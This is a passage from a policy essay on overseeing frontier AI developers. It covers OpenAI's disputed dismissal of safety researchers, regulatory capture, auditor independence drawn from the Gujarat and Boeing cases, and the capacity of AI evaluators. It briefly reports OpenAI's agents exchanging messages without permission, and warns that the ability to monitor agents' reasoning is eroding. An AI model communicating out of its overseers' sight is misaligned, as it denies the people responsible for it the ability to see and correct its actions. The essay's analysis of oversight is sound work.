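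The company and its former employees give different accounts. OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, they did so more than once and the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI's research leaders wrote in a public note on October 9 that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith, as quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

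Balesni and Korbak link their dismissals to their contact with evaluators. Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking its intellectual property, which he denies. Korbak says he heard that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but got no details and nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he points out that talking to METR was part of his job. He believes he was really dismissed for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

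Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards. She also considers the company's explanations inadequate. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

The public evidence does not show who is right. An employee whose job is to talk to evaluators can still give them something they should not have, and a company may have legal reasons not to describe an employee's misconduct. But OpenAI has not published evidence that would let anyone check its claim. Both the company and the former employees have an interest in how people see the dismissals.

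Whichever account is true, the dismissals may discourage other staff from speaking, because colleagues can react only to what they know. According to CNBC, Balesni says former colleagues told him they were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. His claim is second-hand and he is a party to the dispute, but fear is a likely reaction among people who have seen a colleague lose his job and cannot tell which rule he broke.

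If the former employees' accounts are accurate, OpenAI failed to meet several of the conditions in the table. Korbak could hardly have answered an accusation without knowing what he was accused of saying or when. In a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, the three also asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI insists that its policies were clear. Both sides could be right if the company had clear rules about documents but not about conversations with an evaluator who was already allowed to see much of the same material.

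OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's main recommendations to embed outside evaluators, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring and let its researchers talk openly with others. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, welcomes this but points out that the company would have said the same whether or not it meant it. He considers the rules on working with outsiders a key early test. He also mentions Leopold Aschenbrenner, an earlier employee who says OpenAI told him explicitly which action it fired him for. That explanation did not make the company look better, but it gave Aschenbrenner something specific to dispute.

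California's whistleblower protections might not have covered these conversations, because SB 53 does not list outside evaluators such as METR among those whom employees can safely tell. A regulator could close the gap through the conditions of an authorisation. For Developer A, they might work like this:

1. The company writes down what staff may tell the evaluator. By default, this includes anything about the systems under assessment. A named manager answers doubtful cases within a day.
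2. If the company dismisses or reassigns somebody who has worked with the evaluator in the past year, it informs the regulator within two days and gives its reasons in writing.
3. An official reads the evidence in confidence and speaks to the employee.
4. If the official concludes that the company punished permitted contact, the regulator records a finding that the company has breached the condition on evaluator access.

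Developer A would still decide whom to employ, and a court would still settle any claim for unfair dismissal. The regulator should not have a veto over dismissals, because an employee who expected to be fired for poor work could then gain protection by calling an evaluator. Under this procedure, the company could dismiss someone who really had leaked secrets, and at least one person outside the company would have seen the proof.

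### Whether a regulator should seek trust at all

Some people would say that a regulator should not seek a company's trust, because its duty is to the public and a developer in a race has good reason to exploit officials who want to be liked. The New South Wales inspectorate before Gretley supports this view. A regulator that gets too close to a company can end up captured by it, and a company's friendliness is not evidence that its filter works.

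The objection is right that officials should not believe a factual claim just because they get on well with the person making it. California's policy of "trust but verify" does not require them to. Trust in this policy mainly means a division of labour, which Singer and colleagues explain by noting that companies hold much of the expertise.

Regulators have reason to consider whether developers and their staff expect fair treatment, because officials can verify only what they know to look for. When OpenAI's agents began exchanging messages without permission in late May, a regulator would probably have had no indicator for this. It could have found out early only if someone inside the company had mentioned it, and people are more likely to do that if they know what will happen afterwards.

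A strict regulator can give people that confidence by publishing its criteria, listening to replies, protecting confidential information and punishing concealment. A survey of developers' satisfaction would be a poor measure of its success. In the nursing homes, directors who thought the process fair were more satisfied, but their homes did not clearly improve more than others.

A better measure is how many of the problems officials discovered were ones the company already knew about and had reported. In the earlier example, inspection teams found 16 weaknesses at Developer A. Suppose its engineers had already recorded nine of them. Cooperation is working if the company had told the regulator about eight of those nine, but it has broken down if the company had mentioned only two, even if the monthly meetings are pleasant.

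## Keeping the regulator independent and competent

A developer that reports its problems early makes officials' work easier, but after a few years of good cooperation the officials may start to see things as the developer does. Regulatory capture often begins this way. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues) describes the result as a regulatory regime that puts private welfare before public welfare. This can happen without bribery, and the officials may sincerely believe they are being reasonable.

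### How close supervision invites capture

*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on lessons for AI from banking and nuclear power, distinguishes two kinds of capture. *Material capture* is influence through money, above all the prospect of a better-paid job with a company the official oversees. *Cultural capture* happens when officials come to share the outlook of people they constantly deal with, whose work has more prestige than their own.

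Suppose an official earns $180,000 a year supervising Developer A and knows that the company pays its engineers three times as much. Even without a job offer, the official might grade a finding more leniently for fear that a reputation for being difficult would rule one out. Job prospects could also make officials stricter, since a company might want to hire the person who found its worst flaw. Outsiders cannot easily tell which effect is stronger.

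Cultural capture is harder to notice. An official who talks to Developer A's engineers every day will pick up their sense of which dangers are realistic. A lack of technical knowledge makes this worse. Von Knebel argues in *Bridging the Expertise Gap* that regulators who fall behind the technology can no longer ask companies critical questions. They then have to rely on the company's own explanation.

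Supervision is especially exposed to both kinds of capture because officials have wide discretion and use much of it in secret. If an official responds to a bad reading at Developer A with a question instead of an order, the only record may be a confidential note. Companies would share less without that confidentiality, but it means outsiders can't tell whether a year without serious findings reflects a careful developer or lenient officials. The public therefore has some reason to be suspicious of a regulator that developers praise, even if it is doing its job well.

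### Wills's safeguards and their costs

The essay quotes a list of safeguards from Wills's paper on supervising frontier developers. Most are reasonable, but each takes something away from the regulator.

Wills would move supervisors to a different institution at least every five years, so that someone new regularly looks at each company. Supervisors who move take their knowledge of the company with them, and they need time to learn about the next one. If Developer A's regulator rotates its 15 officials every five years, three of them move each year. If each does half the usual amount of work in the first year at a new company, the team loses 300 of its 3,000 working days, which is most of the time a large examination takes. The regulator can limit the loss of knowledge by never moving everyone who knows a company at once.

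A *cooling-off period* bars former supervisors from working for a company they oversaw. Wills suggests several years, longer than the one year that applies to some senior American bank examiners. In AI this would strongly deter applicants, because technical skills go out of date quickly and only a few companies do frontier work. The regulator could pay people while they wait. If three people left each year and each received $200,000 a year for two years, this would cost $1.2 million a year.

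*Horizontal examinations* cover one issue across several companies. For instance, officials could compare how all five developers choose the attacks they use to test their filters. If an official has been too lenient with Developer A, that will be hard to hide once colleagues see what the other four do. At 30 days per company, the comparison would take 150 days. It would also expose each company's secrets to more officials and could tempt them to push every developer towards the same method. If everyone on the team has examined every developer, a cooling-off period would bar them all from working anywhere in the industry.

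Wills also suggests dividing supervision between overlapping agencies, since a company would then have to capture more than one. If two agencies each have a 20% chance of overlooking a problem and work independently, both will overlook it only 4% of the time. But if they read the same company reports and hire the same kinds of people, as they may in practice, the figure will be much closer to 20%. Silicon Valley Bank failed even though both the Federal Reserve and the state of California supervised it. Overlap also means that companies have to answer the same questions twice, and each agency may assume that the other is dealing with a problem.

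Outside organisations can review the supervisors' work, but their reviews often come too late to help. Starling's preliminary findings on Silicon Valley Bank appeared three and a half years after the bank collapsed. A foreign regulator could review Developer A's supervisors every year, but it would need access to the same confidential files as the supervisors.

Wills's remaining suggestions concern how officials work together. Moving work off site reduces socialising with company staff, but evaluators learn less than they would sitting beside the engineers. Hiring people with different views makes it harder for one outlook to dominate, although disagreements slow decisions. An official appointed as devil's advocate can argue against the team's conclusion, but colleagues may learn to ignore the objections if the same person objects to everything.

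### A trial of auditors in Gujarat

There is little direct evidence on how well most of these safeguards work, but much better evidence on the related question of who should choose and pay an auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories must submit a yearly environmental audit.

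The factories had always chosen and paid their own auditors. The state barred audit firms from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row, required their teams to be recertified every two years, and could decertify firms for false reports. But factories could still shop around for a favourable report, and the going price was often too low to cover the cost of measuring the pollution. When independent engineers repeated the measurements, they found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit, and that suspiciously many fell just under it.

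The trial covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half for a reformed system:

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The factory, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Who checks the auditor | Hardly anybody | Engineers from independent colleges, who repeat 20% of readings without warning |
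| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |
| Readings falsely below the limit | 29% | About 6% |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully for factories in the reformed one, which suggests that the incentives, rather than the auditors' character, made the difference. Average pollution from factories in the reformed system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest sites.

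The trial tested the four changes as a package, so its results don't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, without repeat measurements, a better-paid auditor could still write a false report. The old system limited auditors to three consecutive years, but this rotation did not produce honest reports while factories still chose the next auditor.

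The result does not fully carry over to AI. An engineer can return to a chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant with the same equipment, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Random assignment also needs enough auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, while few organisations can assess a frontier model. And factories probably cleaned up because the state punished high readings, sometimes by having a factory's electricity cut off. A truthful report on a frontier developer might change little if no authority could act on it.

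Even so, current plans for AI look more like Gujarat's old system than its new one. CNA reports that under the White House accord, the companies hire their own external auditors. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* finds the same weakness in proposals for independent verification organisations, private bodies that would hold a government licence to check developers. Developers would typically select and pay the organisation that certifies them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to retain such organisations, and Connecticut has already enacted a pilot with up to five of them.

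AI Frontiers would instead make developers buy liability insurance. Insurers would have a strong reason to assess the danger carefully, because they would lose their own money if they misjudged it. But they would have to price disasters that have never happened, and they can't lose more than the capital they hold.

A central pool would be simpler. Developer A and its competitors could pay a fee into a common fund. The regulator would choose an evaluator by lot from a qualified list and pay it from the fund. A second team would repeat a fifth of the tests. According to CNBC, Anthropic says that evaluators' funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

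### Boeing and the 737 MAX

A regulator can also come to depend on a company by letting the company's staff do regulatory work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) appoints employees of aircraft manufacturers to approve many parts of a design on its behalf. These employees are supposed to represent the FAA, but the manufacturer pays them. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

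Boeing's 737 MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. In the early design, it could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. After test flights, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at low speeds, but some FAA officials who needed to know about these changes were unaware of them. MCAS relied on a single sensor. False readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

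A US House committee's final report, published in September 2020, described several cases in which Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of a problem and did not tell the agency. It also disclosed a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot training group about MCAS.

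Delegation was only one cause, since a poor design and misleading information would also have caused trouble for a regulator that did more of the work itself. But the FAA had left itself badly placed to notice these problems. The stronger version of MCAS was a material change, and the FAA depended on Boeing to explain how much it mattered.

Congress reformed the system in December 2020 without abolishing it. The FAA now approves each company employee who will represent it, and a manager who interferes with these representatives can face a civil penalty. The law also limits delegation for critical new features until the FAA has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. In February 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, although it could still retaliate through representatives' pay.

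In 2019 the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft. In September 2025 it cautiously returned part of that task, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. An AI regulator could adopt a similar arrangement for Developer A's weekly filter tests. The developer would run most of them and officials would run the rest, but officials would take over all the tests if the two sets of results diverged.

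### Who could supervise frontier AI now

Sharing the tests in this way requires officials who can run them. The US government's testing centre is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until this autumn. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). METR and Redwood Research spent roughly $400,000 on computing for a single investigation of the OpenAI break-in. At that rate, computing for 25 investigations would use up the centre's annual budget and leave nothing for salaries.

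The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April officials dismissed a new director, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of hiring him. Hyperdimensional adds that the remaining staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis that followed the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos model. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, has been acting director since then.

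The centre's funding may increase. Representative Jay Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the proposal because he could not yet say exactly what the centre would need, FedScoop reports. The senior Democrat on the committee said she would have supported the amendment.

The centre has limited authority as well as a limited budget. It cannot order a developer to change or withdraw a model. Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that the centre tests models under voluntary agreements and describes itself as industry's main point of contact in government, not as an independent evaluator.

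Its independence from politicians is in doubt too. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to two of the president's advisers, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and funding. Both could happen, but the centre has also stopped publishing its evaluations, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether anyone had interfered with them.

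The EU's AI Office has far more power. It can demand documents from the providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and have them restricted or withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In 2025 the European Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, only some of whom work on the safety of frontier models. The office is part of the Commission, which also promotes European AI, so the office could face pressure to treat European developers leniently. A panel of scientists who must be independent of AI providers offers some protection against this, because it can alert the office to serious risks.

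The private evaluators are growing quickly, though from a small base:

| Body | Size or funding | What it can do if a developer refuses to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, United States | $10 million a year | Very little |
| AI Security Institute, United Kingdom | About $80 million a year | Very little; it also works by agreement |
| AI Office, European Union | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Investigate, fine, restrict or withdraw a model |
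| METR, non-profit | Fewer than 50 full-time staff; about $71 million in commitments in six months | Publish that it has lost access |
| Vals AI, for profit | About 30 staff; a $40 million funding round | Publish results from public models |

The figures for METR and Vals AI come from CNBC. METR's commitments over half a year were about seven times the annual budget of the US government's centre. A large increase in donations can help METR hire, but it does not give it legal powers.

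### Whether evaluators are too close to the companies

In Krywko's article, two academics argue against embedding evaluators. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, says that auditors who get a badge and a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She also expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial, whatever technical reasons companies give for them.

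METR's account of its own work provides the best argument for evaluating developers up close, because the flaws it found at Anthropic would have been hard to see from a distance. METR told CNBC that it took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face break-in. It has also publicly contradicted the developers it evaluates, most recently over Anthropic's August risk report. An evaluator captured by the company would probably have let that report pass.

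This is encouraging, but METR's staff have had permanent desks at Anthropic only since October, and friendships and a shared outlook take longer than that to develop. Hatheway notes that METR also receives computing credits from the developers it works with. An evaluator that needs these credits to do its work has something to lose, even though they are not a fee. Accenture's tie is more direct, because Anthropic is paying for its work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's report whether an auditor would stop getting business after an unfavourable report. A firm that depends on one developer for much of its income would have to consider that before publishing.

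Personal ties to developers are harder to avoid. Nearly 70% of people with new doctorates in AI go straight to the private sector, according to Hatheway, so many of those who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and worked at OpenAI before that. If a regulator excluded such people, its staff would have few connections in the industry and little idea where to look for problems.

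A more practical rule would address the strongest ties. Nobody who owns shares or share options in a developer should assess any developer, because a finding against one company can raise the value of another. New recruits could wait two years before assessing their former employer, and assess its competitors in the meantime. The regulator would lose some of their most useful knowledge during that time, though the recruits could still tell colleagues which questions to ask.

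Higher pay would help recruitment, but public salary rules often prevent it. One way round them is a body that the industry funds and the government supervises, like FINRA in the securities industry. Thomas (2026) proposed one for AI in April, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for something similar in July. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* argues that industry funding would let such a body pay market wages. But in that version every member company would have a seat on the board, and developers would lend staff to the committees that write the audit rules. The people filling the knowledge gap would still work for the developers, which is uncomfortably close to Boeing's arrangement with the FAA. A compulsory fee could fund the same wages without giving companies seats on the board.

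### Holding other people's secrets

A supervisor that collects sensitive information from every frontier developer becomes a target for spies and thieves, as Wills warns. The risk of a breach rises with each additional organisation that holds the information. If five organisations each keep a copy of the same file, and each has an independent 2% chance of a serious breach in a year, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one will have a breach that year (1 − 0.98^5). Overlapping agencies and outside reviewers therefore protect against capture but make a breach more likely.

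*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* suggests that supervisors who need to examine a model's internal workings do so at the developer's offices and leave without a copy of the weights. Developer A's regulator could extend this to training code and unfixed jailbreaks. It would record what its officials examined and concluded, and Developer A would have to keep the original evidence for five years. The weakness is that the company then holds the proof, so officials should keep a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents.

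### What the regulator should publish

If so much has to stay secret, outsiders need other ways to judge whether officials are doing their job. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI should answer questions about control with a named person, a date, a number and a power to stop, which someone must have used or tested. The full record would go to a supervisor, and the public would get a summary. The existence of a record could never be kept secret, even if its contents were.

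Applied to Developer A's regulator, an annual report might contain the following:

| What it publishes | What outsiders could learn | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Findings by grade, and how many are past their deadline | Whether officials follow up | Officials can keep the numbers low by grading leniently |
| Who discovered each serious problem first | Whether officials look in the right places | A quiet year provides few cases |
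| How many decisions changed after somebody challenged them | Whether objections have any effect | Small changes count as much as large ones |
| Where staff came from and where they went next | How strong the job ties are | It reveals nothing about shared outlook |
| Budget, vacancies and unfinished examinations | Whether the regulator can do its work | A full team may still lack the right skills |
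| When it last used or rehearsed a suspension | Whether the power works in practice | A rehearsal is easier than an emergency |

The results of repeated tests would be especially useful, because they can reveal bias without revealing any secrets. Suppose a second team repeats 100 of the tests done by Developer A's evaluator, and 11 come out differently. If the evaluator made honest mistakes, about half of them should have favoured the company. The probability that all 11 would do so by chance is 1 in 2,048 (0.5^11). A journalist could calculate this without knowing what any of the tests were about.

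Because the regulator oversees only five developers, even totals can reveal which company a finding concerns. If the report lists one critical finding and everybody knows that Developer A switched off its assistant in March, readers can infer that the finding is about Developer A. The regulator could accept this for serious findings, since the American nuclear regulator already publishes each plant's results. It could withhold minor findings for a year, so that developers have less reason to hide them. If it withholds anything for longer, it should state the reason, the date it will review the decision, and the name of the official who made it.
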